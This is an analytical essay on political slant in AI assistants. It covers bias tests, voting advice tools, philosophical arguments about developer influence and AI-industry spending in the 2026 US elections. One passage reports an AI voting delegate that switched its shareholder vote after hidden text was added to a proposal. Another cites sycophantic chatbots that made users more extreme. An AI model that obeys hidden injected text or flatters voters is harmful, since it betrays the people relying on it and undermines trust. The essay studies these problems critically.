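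The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, more on liberal questions than on conservative ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above 0.

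Newer models followed OpenAI's standard better than older ones, at least as graded by OpenAI's own model. The results don't show how much a score of 0.1 would affect a voter. The grader may also share the faults of the models it assesses. If GPT-5 treats a contested claim as common sense, it may not mark down a GPT-5 answer that does the same.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be higher. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If a similar share of ChatGPT responses concerned elections, and all the biased responses were among them, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the election responses.

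The most serious gap in OpenAI's test for voters is web search, which OpenAI left out because it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. A ChatGPT model could pass the test and still give slanted answers about a Senate race because of the sources it retrieved. Grok's lean towards Republicans, for instance, seemed to come mostly from its searches.

OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model. OpenAI's reason is that a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. Bernard doubts that refusing to discuss a topic is a symptom of political bias, unless one adopts the view of free speech and censorship now common on the American right. That doubt seems fair when a model refuses both sides equally, but not when it helps one side and refuses the other.

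### Asking people which answers seem slanted

Researchers can also ask members of the public to judge slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans assess answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left, and Republicans saw a stronger lean. Participants saw less slant in answers when the researchers had told the models to be neutral.

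Many Democrats noticed a lean towards their own side, which is significant because they had less reason to complain about it. The method also doesn't rely on one model to judge another, and it suits anyone who thinks neutrality means keeping both sides' trust.

But people can only judge what they see, so a reader who knows nothing about a ballot measure won't notice that an answer left out its cost.

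### Why outside tests disagree

The Washington Post compared the models behind six chatbots in 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, and Arya, from the conservative social network Gab. It asked for short answers on subjects such as taxes, policing and the Electoral College. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok leaned right more often than the other chatbots but gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

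OpenAI replied that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and works to reduce political bias. Its own test had found little bias on neutral questions, and GPT-5 had treated the two sides equally in 89% of Anthropic's pairs. These results may differ from the Post's partly because the models differed, but the same model could also do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

A model could pass Anthropic's test and still give voters one-sided answers. Suppose it writes equally good essays when asked to defend the Electoral College and when asked to attack it. But when a voter asks a neutral question about whether the country should keep the Electoral College and requests a brief answer, the model gives only the arguments for abolishing it. Anthropic's test includes some requests for opinions, but most of its tasks are more like the requests for essays.

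The Post's approach is closer to how an undecided voter might ask about an issue. But requiring short answers probably exaggerates the slant, because a model might have included the other side in a longer answer. The Post also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

Quizzes give different results again. Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass and a 16-question Pew quiz, asking each question three times in separate chats and using the most common answer. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, but the Pew quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal". Arya scored at the far conservative end of the Pew scale, yet it frequently gave left-leaning answers in the Post's test. Arya also changed its answer on 42.5% of the quiz questions.

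Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Brookings suggests this is because it runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine that draws on a wide range of sources. A company can apparently make an assistant look conservative by changing its citations without changing its answers much.

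Gemini did well in both Anthropic's test and the Post's, and it refused to answer the quizzes. The agreement among these results is better evidence than any single score, but the tests mostly concern policy issues and don't measure how an assistant would describe two candidates for county judge.

Brookings wants a shared industry standard that outsiders can apply, and criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency about their tests. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic has published enough for others to repeat its test. However, a company could train its models to do well on published questions. Anthropic also wants a shared standard, and by April 2026 it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

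Outsiders can also test whether a company's models follow its published rules, as *SpecEval* (2025) does. Its main analysis uses a judge model from the same company as the model being tested. The audit isn't specific to politics, but the approach would suit election questions. If OpenAI's judge model classified ChatGPT's answers as breaking OpenAI's rule against steering, the company couldn't attribute the result to an outsider's definition of neutrality.

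### The US government's definition

The American government applies its own definition of neutrality to the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Brookings, the order is meant to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It associates ideological bias with concepts including "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

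The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Unintended slant would therefore not break this part of the order, although much of the slant that researchers find may be unintended. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing rules, issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documentation on their models. The guidance doesn't set a minimum score on any test of bias.

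These rules don't directly govern what ChatGPT tells a voter at home, but they could affect it, because a company that sells to the government may find it easier to train one model for everyone. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, places Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show that political pressure caused the test, and Anthropic says it had reported political bias assessments for its models since February 2025, before the order.

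Supporters can argue that the government, like any customer, may refuse to buy a biased product, especially with money from taxpayers of every party. They can also point to tests, most of which have found that mainstream chatbots lean left, and to the historically inaccurate images of America's founders that Gemini produced in 2024, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. An official who uses an assistant to summarise research on policing has good reason to want an accurate summary, whichever party it suits.

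The main objection is that the government then decides what counts as neutral. Brookings accepts that chatbots have leaned left but sees the administration's demands as conservative values presented as neutrality. The listed concepts support this criticism, since American conservatives tend to reject them. Suppose a federal employee asks whether lenders treat black and white applicants differently, and good studies find that they do. The order's demand for truth would favour reporting those studies. But a vendor worried about losing its contract might train the model to play them down, because officials could see them as a claim about systemic racism.

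Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative in response to the change of government, but it ran its tests in 2025, before the budget office issued its guidance. A later administration could keep the demand for "ideological neutrality" and replace the list with ideas it associates with the right.

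## Where does informing a voter end and deciding for them begin?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) say in *Position* that all AI in politics should "inform and enable choices, not make them", which is much the same principle that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their assistants. To follow it, a developer needs to know where informing a choice ends and making it begins. The developer could plausibly draw that line in at least four places, but each works in easy cases and fails in harder ones.

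### Facts and recommendations

The simplest rule lets an assistant state facts but not recommend a candidate. A voter who asks when registration closes and gets a date still decides for herself what to do with it. An assistant that tells her to vote for Adams comes much closer to making the decision for her.

The rule fails when selecting facts has the same effect as recommending a candidate. Suppose Brown voted to cut the town's bus service but also brought the town a hospital. An assistant that mentions only the buses hasn't recommended anyone, but a voter who reads nothing else will probably choose Adams. The rule also forbids some recommendations that decide almost nothing for the voter. A voter might say she will support whichever candidate has promised to keep the number 12 bus. If only Adams has promised that, naming Adams just reports a fact.

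### Means and ends

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed that citizens in a democracy choose the aims of their society while politicians and experts work out the means. Few people have time to learn how a tax credit affects rents, but anyone can judge how much they care about low rents. Under the same division of labour, a voter would choose the aims and an AI assistant would say which candidate serves them best.

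This works well for a voter who wants shorter hospital waits and asks which of two ballot measures would pay for more nurses. It works less well for Mia Taylor, who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt and was torn between Karen Bass and Nithya Raman. If Taylor liked Raman better, the right vote depended on how much extra risk of a Pratt victory she would accept for a chance of electing Raman. Only she could decide that, because it is a question about her aims, even though Claude's advice to vote for Bass looks like advice about means.

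People also care about means for their own sake. Someone who wants less crime may oppose facial recognition by the police however well it works. And candidates have positions on many issues, so an assistant that picks the candidate with the best housing plan also picks her positions on abortion and policing, which the voter may never have mentioned.

### Reasons and bare verdicts

A voter who is given only a candidate's name can do little except accept or ignore it. If the assistant adds that the candidate, Adams, voted for the bus budget in March and links to the council's record, the voter can check the claim in a minute and reject the advice if the claim is wrong.

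However, she can check only the reasons she gets. The assistant might give only accurate links about Adams and still leave out his vote to close the library. A long list of reasons may also discourage her from checking any of them. A bare verdict is sometimes easier to check than a reasoned one. For example, a voting advice application may give only a percentage for each party, but anyone with the published method can recalculate it.

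### Declared and inferred values

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who writes Free Systems, wants an assistant to use the values a voter states, not ones it infers. If a user says she cares about fiscal responsibility, the assistant shouldn't decide from her age or neighbourhood that she really cares about something else. A retired teacher who says schools matter most to her has good reason to object if the assistant ranks candidates by their pension plans.

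But many voters have declared very little, even to themselves. A reader who commented on Hall's essay guessed that 95% of voters haven't thought through all the relevant issues. An assistant that followed Hall's rule literally could not advise these voters on most of the ballot.

An assistant could ask voters what they value, but its questions may shape their answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, so nobody can simply observe them. They compare ordinary polls, which record people's first reactions, with deliberative polls, in which the same people answer again after learning about the issue and discussing it. If a voter's answer changes, she has declared two different values, and the assistant still has to know which one to use.

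Inferring people's policy preferences can also serve them better than relying on their declared politics. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors (2026) trained six language models on some of the choices that volunteers made between random pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, then had the models predict other choices. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The models tended to predict better than a rule that assumed everyone on the left preferred Lula's policies and everyone on the right preferred Bolsonaro's.

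An assistant that relied on the statement "I'm on the left" would therefore have misjudged some of these people more often than one that reasoned from their specific choices. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may predict better. But these models worked from the volunteers' own policy choices, which is very different from guessing someone's politics from her name or postcode.

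In all these failures, the assistant settles something that the voter left open, such as which facts matter or how much risk to accept. A better test than any of the four lines is which open points an answer settles, and whether the voter can see and reverse each choice. By this test, an inference is much less worrying if the assistant checks it with the voter by asking, "You seem to care more about rents than taxes. Is that right?"

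### When advice replaces judgement

Even a voter who can see and reverse every choice may simply accept what the assistant says. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer is that an authority has to serve the people it directs. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for this:

1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't.
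2. On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. The authority bases its directives on those same reasons.

Raz holds that a directive from such an authority replaces a person's own reasons for doing something else, as in the strict version of deference. He was writing about commands that people have a duty to obey, and nobody has a duty to obey Claude. But some philosophers extend the idea to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) discusses Linda Zagzebski's argument that authority over what people believe closely parallels authority over what they do.

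Suppose a voter leans towards one candidate for county judge because a friend recommended him, and an AI assistant then recommends his opponent. The assistant's advice has replaced her judgement if she drops her friend's recommendation without comparing it with the assistant's.

Raz didn't think this had to be a loss. In his view, a person who follows an authority or takes advice remains self-reliant because she used her own judgement in deciding to do so. He also distinguished conforming to a reason from complying with it. The voter conforms if she votes for the judge her reasons favour, but she complies only if she does so because she understands those reasons.

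If an AI assistant tracks a voter's reasons better than she does, deferring to it helps her choose the candidate those reasons support, but it doesn't help her choose that candidate for those reasons. For a patient, taking the right pill is enough. A voter also needs to understand her choice so that she can notice if a judge she voted for turns out badly, or argue with a neighbour who voted the other way.

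How much she loses by deferring also depends on the question. Raz valued autonomy because it makes people "part creators of their own moral world". She could reasonably let an AI work out which candidate for judge would run a more punctual courtroom, because answering that herself would do little to shape her moral world. Deciding whether to support a party that would ban abortion would shape it much more, so she would lose more by deferring on that, even if the advice were equally good.

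The third condition is hard for her to check, because the assistant's answer may rest on her reasons or on a default she doesn't know about. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that Raz's claim about self-reliance depends on this requirement, although other parts of Raz's work conflict with it. If Kirby is right, a voter who has no way of finding out how good an assistant is gives up some of her self-reliance by deferring to it, even if she is lucky and it is excellent.

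Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, rejects Raz's starting point. He argues that it is the wrong kind of reason to give one person authority over another that the other would act better on her own reasons by obeying. For example, a friend who always picks better restaurants than you do has no right to decide where you eat. The objection has little force against advice a voter can ignore, but much more against a system that fills in her ballot.

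### What voting advice applications make public

Voting advice applications make it much easier to find out how a result was reached. In Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, users agree with, disagree with or stay neutral on a few dozen statements that the parties have also answered. A party scores two points when its answer matches the user's, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they are opposed. Users can make the statements they care about count double.

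Free Systems reports that Wahl-O-Mat drew over 21 million users in 2021, and that the Dutch StemWijzer had nearly 7 million in the week before the 2017 election.

The designers still make choices that affect the parties, but everyone can see those choices. In 2019, Wahl-O-Mat let users compare their answers with only eight parties at a time. Volt, a small party, sued on the grounds that this put small parties at a disadvantage, and a court in Cologne agreed. Volt could bring the case because the limit was visible. A party that suspects an AI assistant of leaving it out has no comparable rule to challenge.

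Openness has drawbacks too. A party can give a popular answer it doesn't intend to act on. A voter can't ask about a subject the statements leave out, and the format suits national parties far better than two candidates for county judge who have published almost nothing. An assistant can discuss all of this with a voter. Hall suggests combining the two by having election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish party positions in a form every assistant can look up.

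### One voter, three issues, two parties

Even when positions are agreed, someone has to choose a matching rule. In this invented example, 5 means strong agreement with a proposal and 1 means strong disagreement.

| Proposal | Voter | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Spend more on buses | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Build homes on farmland | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Party X agrees with the voter completely on wages and buses but strongly opposes her on housing. Party Y is lukewarm about the first two and close to her on the third. A common way to measure the distance between voter and party is

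distance = w₁|v₁ − p₁|ᵏ + w₂|v₂ − p₂|ᵏ + w₃|v₃ − p₃|ᵏ

where v is the voter's position on an issue, p is the party's, and w is the weight of the issue. The exponent k determines how heavily large disagreements count. When k is 1, a gap of four points counts four times as much as a gap of one. When k is 2, it counts sixteen times as much. The party with the smaller distance is the match.

| Rule | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Match |
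|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, k = 1 | 4 | 5 | X |
| Housing counts double, k = 1 | 8 | 6 | Y |
| Equal weights, k = 2 | 16 | 9 | Y |
| Wages and buses count double, k = 2 | 16 | 17 | X |

Each of these rules is defensible. Setting k to 2 suits a voter who can't accept a party that flatly opposes her on any issue, while setting it to 1 suits a voter who would accept a big disagreement on one issue to get full agreement on two others. Hardly anyone has an opinion about k, so the designer chooses it for them.

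The weights are easier to understand, but the match is just as sensitive to them. With k at 1, the match switches to Party Y once housing counts for more than 1⅓ times as much as each of the other issues. Suppose the voter tells an assistant, "Housing matters most to me." The assistant should name Party X if it treats this as a weight of 1.2, but Party Y if it treats it as 1.5. It may never settle on a number, and it could interpret the same sentence differently tomorrow. It could leave the decision to her by saying that Party X is closer unless housing matters over a third more to her than each of the other two issues.

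### Should an assistant recommend anyone?

Hall thinks that an assistant fails voters when it declines to recommend anyone and sets out the candidates' claims instead. In Free Systems, he argues that someone who asks whom to vote for wants to know which candidate would deliver what she cares about. (Refusal has a separate defence as a form of neutrality.)

He describes two extremes that an adviser should avoid. The "Enlightened Absolutist" puts its own judgment above the voter's and tries to reshape her priorities. The sycophant accepts everything she says and keeps inconvenient facts from her.

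Suppose a voter wants lower rents and believes a rent freeze would achieve this. An absolutist adviser would tell her to care about economic growth instead. A sycophantic one would find the candidate who promises a freeze and congratulate her on her choice. Hall's adviser would accept lower rents as her aim, tell her what research has found about freezes, and check whether each candidate's record matches their promises. It would also tell her when it had too little information to judge, which would often be the case in local races.

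Voters may have trouble recognising a sycophantic chatbot. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that agreed with people made them more extreme and more certain. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as biased, although both kinds were equally biased in opposite directions.

Hall's approach is weakest where the adviser judges candidates' records. A vote against a housing bill may mean that a candidate doesn't care about rents, or that she expected the bill to raise them. An assistant that reports a gap between her promises and her record has chosen between these explanations, possibly without the voter noticing. Hall has built a prototype that exposes some of these choices by letting users write a "constitution" for the adviser and see how its advice changes. This would help voters who are interested in writing one, but they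 probably need the least help.

Hall discloses that he is a paid consultant for Meta, which has its own AI assistant, but says his writing is independent of that work.

Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should be "kept well clear" of formal democratic decisions. They argue that people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote, with protections for basic rights and permanent minorities, meets that standard. The losers can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. If a language model works out the collective decision, nobody can retrace how it did so, and the losers can reasonably suspect that someone tampered with the result.

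They are much more hopeful about what they call the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold politicians to account. There, a model could explain a complicated text in simple language or help someone who struggles with the national language. They don't think the models of 2025 could be trusted with this work, but they expect developers to be able to train models for it.

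Hall therefore disagrees with Lazar and Manuali less than it first appears. A voter who asks an assistant for advice is in the informal sphere, and the election is still a count of votes that people cast themselves. But Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp boundary between the informal and formal spheres, and deference makes the boundary harder to draw. If thousands of voters copy an assistant's choices onto their ballots, the count is as transparent as before, but nobody can retrace how the assistant arrived at those choices. Even if all the advice were good, there would still be the question of whether one assistant should have such power over a whole electorate.

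### Agents that vote for people

At the far end of the scale, the assistant casts the vote itself, and shareholder voting comes closest to this. Hall reports that the bank JPMorgan is replacing the firms that advise it on shareholder votes with an AI system, which would cover $7 trillion of its clients' assets. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) says such software could give small investors a voice, but warns that it may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others' and that investors may stop paying attention.

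In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall describes building an AI delegate to vote for him. He and Claude wrote down his views on how companies should be run, and he then gave the delegate a politically charged shareholder proposal to Microsoft. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. When he added text to the proposal that a model can read but a person can't see, the delegate switched to yes. He also built an AI adviser that agreed with a leading advisory firm on over 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to his instructions noticeably changed how often it agreed. He concluded that AI should be one adviser among many, and that he wouldn't let his delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

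Proposals for public elections go further. In *One Person, One Bot*, every citizen's agent would vote on each bill, with as much freedom as the citizen chose to give it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes ballots with hundreds of questions. The agent would vote by itself when confident of its owner's view and ask her otherwise. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her, so that both learned how reliable its guesses were.

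Letting an AI vote on people's behalf is attractive because those without the time to study hundreds of questions would still have a say in them. In a thought experiment in The Fulcrum, a state builds a clone of each citizen from social media, tax returns and streaming accounts and lets it fill in the ballot, and turnout rises to nearly 90%. The clones rely entirely on inferred values, and many of the citizens they represent would presumably never know what was on the ballot.

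AI Frontiers also gives the main objection, that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. An agent that votes on preferences recorded last year skips the process that might have changed them. There is some evidence against delegating even to other people. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which groups whose members could delegate their votes did worse than groups in which everyone voted, and worse than groups whose members could abstain instead. Participants found it hard to tell who would make a good delegate.

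Agents that are right about nearly everyone can still get the result wrong. Suppose 55% of voters support a ballot measure, and each agent has a 10% chance of misreading its owner, whichever side she is on. The measure gets 54% and passes, because most of the errors cancel out. Now suppose the agents never misread opponents but still misread 10% of supporters. They are right about 94.5% of voters, up from 90%, but the measure gets only 49.5% and fails. A supporter who checked her agent's vote might discover the mistake, but she couldn't tell from it that all the other mistakes also counted against the measure.

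## Would developer influence be wrong even if the advice were good?

Suppose the AI assistant in the example town gives excellent advice. Because its default favours experience in office, the ten voters torn between buses and taxes choose Adams, who wins by 58 votes to 42 and turns out to be a good mayor. Brown's supporters might still object that a company nobody elected decided who would govern them. Political philosophers have developed at least four arguments for this objection that don't depend on the advice being bad.

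### Unequal influence

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that democracy matters because it keeps some people from standing above others as their superiors. If a few people have more opportunity than everyone else to influence decisions that bind them all, the rest are their inferiors in that respect. Applied to AI advice, the argument runs:

1. Citizens should have equal opportunity to influence political decisions.
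2. A developer whose default sways many votes has far more opportunity to influence an election than any citizen has.
3. The developer's influence is therefore objectionable, whichever candidate it helps.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano gives a reason to accept the first premise. People disagree about what is good for society, and their judgements tend to favour interests like their own. Someone with a greater say will therefore tend to favour those interests, however sincere they are. An engineer who never takes the bus may underrate the town's buses without noticing, and still believe the assistant's advice is excellent.

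The obvious reply is that influence has never been equal. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election and found that many voters got their political ideas from better-informed people around them. Newspapers, parties and churches have also always had more influence than ordinary citizens. Lazar and Manuali accept that actual influence can't be equal. They think people's equal standing is affirmed by making all political power ultimately subject to a procedure in which every citizen has an equal right to take part, as Brown's supporters and everyone else did with one vote each.

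This shows that unequal influence is wrong in itself only if nearly all politics is wrong. But anyone in Erie County could become an opinion leader by reading a lot and talking to the neighbours, whereas very few people will ever set ChatGPT's defaults. Very few people will ever own a newspaper either, so someone who accepts Kolodny's premise should probably object to press barons too.

An assistant may also make voters more equal to one another. With its help, a nurse with two jobs can get through a long ballot about as well as a retired lawyer with a free weekend. But it can also increase the developer's influence relative to both of them. Estlund argued in *Political Quality* (2000) that equal influence may not be worth insisting on if some inequality would bring more and better political discussion.

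Voters also choose their assistant and may ignore it. This is a good answer to a complaint from any of the 30 voters who asked for advice, but not to one from the 34 Brown supporters who never consulted an assistant and have to live under Adams anyway. Those supporters have no right to pick their neighbours' advisers, so their complaint has to be about the developer's power rather than their neighbours' decision to listen.

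### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The argument against developers is similar:

1. A company dominates people if it can interfere in their choices as it pleases and they have no control over that power.
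2. A developer can change what voters read about a candidate as it pleases, and they have no control over this.
3. The developer therefore dominates the voters who rely on its assistant, even if it never tries to help anyone win.

Good advice doesn't excuse the developer's influence here, just as kindness doesn't excuse the master's power. But it is less clear whether a developer interferes with voters at all. Pettit counts covert manipulation of people's beliefs as interference, but not honest persuasion, so an assistant that openly gives a voter accurate reasons to prefer Adams doesn't interfere with her choice. A hidden default that breaks ties looks more like manipulation, although the developer may not have intended it to favour anyone.

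Unlike a slave, a voter can leave by closing the app. This is a strong objection if the voter can tell that something is wrong, but people don't leave because of a slant they can't see. Critics of Pettit also object that the mere ability to interfere is too weak a test for domination, since a large enough group of neighbours could gang up on almost anyone. But a developer doesn't need to organise a group. If xAI's account is right, one employee changed what Grok told everyone on X.

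Pettit later proposed a "tough luck" test in *On the People's Terms* (2012). When a decision goes against them, citizens should be able to put it down to bad luck and not to someone else's will working against them. Brown's supporters can do that if they lost because more of their neighbours preferred Adams. If they learn that a hidden setting decided the election, they can't tell whether the result was bad luck or design. The developer could assure them that it meant no harm, but they would still depend on its goodwill, which is what Pettit objects to. Outside control over such settings would address his objection better than the developer's assurance.

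### Being right doesn't make anyone the boss

Estlund's best-known reply to rule by experts, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up your cigarettes. The argument can be extended to AI advice:

1. Nobody has authority over others unless every reasonable point of view among them could accept the basis for it.
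2. Reasonable people disagree about who knows best in politics.
3. Knowing best therefore gives nobody a right to rule.
4. A developer whose assistant settles elections is in effect ruling.
5. The quality of its advice therefore gives it no right to do so.

The fourth premise is doubtful. Adams governs the town, and his authority comes from the vote. The developer can't tax anyone or close a road, and voters have no duty to do what its assistant recommends. So this is the weakest of the four arguments against ordinary advice.

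Suppose the developer's staff correctly believe that Brown would be a disaster and set the default to stop him. On Estlund's view, being right wouldn't entitle them to make that decision for the town.

### Nobody can vote the developer out

The argument from accountability starts from an ordinary feature of elections:

1. People with power over public decisions should answer to those affected, who should be able to remove them.
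2. Voters can remove a mayor but not the people who set an assistant's defaults.
3. A developer that can decide elections therefore has power for which it doesn't properly answer.

Voters can't remove an AI developer, but they can't remove a newspaper editor or a bishop either. Developers also answer to customers, courts and their own employees, and elected politicians can pass laws about AI. Regulation is the best of these replies, because it gives all citizens some control over the developer, including those who never use its products. But this reply is much weaker if the developer can influence who gets elected. AI companies and their executives had a direct interest in who won elections in 2026, because AI regulation was an election issue.

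### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, campaigned on opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

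The filings in the table are collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, and in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Independent expenditures pay for advertising and other efforts for or against a candidate without the campaign's involvement. The larger totals presumably include other costs, such as general advertising about AI.

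| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Public First Action, a nonprofit that need not name its donors; Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
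| Independent expenditures | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic runs these groups. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that both companies have stressed their independence from them. It also says that OpenAI's global policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) says it gave Public First Action $40 million for public education and policy work, on terms that forbid using the money to influence any candidate's election.

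Filings collected by Transformer show that Public First Action had passed about $23 million to the network's two party committees by the end of September. All of this could have come from donors other than Anthropic, since the nonprofit had raised over $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But a donation for a group's educational work can free up other money for its campaigns. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, which donates employees' voluntary contributions to candidates of both parties, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

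Meta committed $65 million to four super PACs to back AI-friendly politicians in state elections, apparently because it feared a patchwork of state rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. It later got $25 million back, Anastasakos reports in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Musk, whose company makes Grok, spent over $445 million on the elections, more than all these groups together, though his political interests go far beyond AI.

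The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to Citation Needed, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A voter in that district could have asked ChatGPT or Claude whether Bores would make a good congressman. OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign against him, while Anthropic's chief executive had given to the network supporting him.

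This spending isn't evidence that either company's model is slanted. Political donations don't predict a model's lean very well. The Brockmans gave $50 million mostly to Republican campaigns, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always named the Democrat in Convovo's forced-choice test. To detect a slant on AI regulation, auditors would have to ask assistants about many pairs of candidates who disagree about it and check whether the answers favour the developer's side. Nobody seems to have published such an audit.

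The conflict of interest is a problem even without evidence of slant. We expect a judge to step aside from a case about a company she owns shares in, even if nobody has shown that she would rule unfairly. One reason is that outsiders can't see what influenced her, and voters are in much the same position with an assistant. The $8.2 million spent against Bores appears in public filings, but a change to a system prompt would cost almost nothing and might never become public.

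Advertising also turned out to be an unreliable way to win. Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party expected to win. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A company that can't get the results it wants through advertising has more reason to value its assistant's influence, though there is no sign that any company has acted on this. Employees may be one check. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after massive pushback from OpenAI's staff.

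### How far is an assistant like a newspaper?

Most defences of developer influence mention newspapers, which can also influence votes. Several British papers, including *The Sun*, switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz estimated in 2009 that the switch persuaded between 10% and 25% of the papers' readers to vote Labour. No experiment has found an effect that large from an assistant with its default settings, and Britain didn't conclude that newspapers should stop endorsing parties.

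| | Newspaper | AI assistant | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Open in endorsements, less so in the choice of stories | The developer usually claims neutrality, and any slant is hidden | Only for the choice of stories |
| Text | The same for every reader | A private conversation with each user | No |
| Rivals | Many national papers, but often only one local paper | A few large assistants | Yes, for local news |
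| Speed of change | Overnight, in print | Minutes, often without notice | For speed, not for visibility |
| Responsibility | A named editor | A named company, but usually no named person | Partly |

Readers can discount a source's bias if they know about it. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found in 2011 that American newspaper endorsements influenced readers less when they were predictable, for example when a left-leaning paper backed a Democrat. A voter can't make the same adjustment for an AI assistant if she doesn't know which way it leans.

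The biggest difference between a newspaper and an assistant is that the assistant's conversations are private. If the local paper runs an unfair article about Brown, he can read it and demand a correction, and another paper can take up his case. He never sees the thirty conversations in which an assistant described him. On the other hand, a voter can ask the assistant for the best case for Brown and get one in seconds, which she can't do with a newspaper.

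The number of rivals matters less to this comparison than one might expect, because a town with one newspaper has long depended on one editor for news about its mayor. But that editor influences only one town, while an assistant advises voters in every town.

A developer could make the analogy more accurate by publishing its instructions for political answers, announcing each change, and naming someone responsible for them, as a newspaper names its editor. It couldn't easily make the conversations public, but it could publish its usual answers to common questions about each race.

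The newspaper comparison is therefore a good reply to the argument from equality, because we already tolerate much unequal influence. It is a much weaker reply to the arguments from domination and accountability, since we tolerate powerful newspapers partly because everyone can see what they print.

### If elections turn out better

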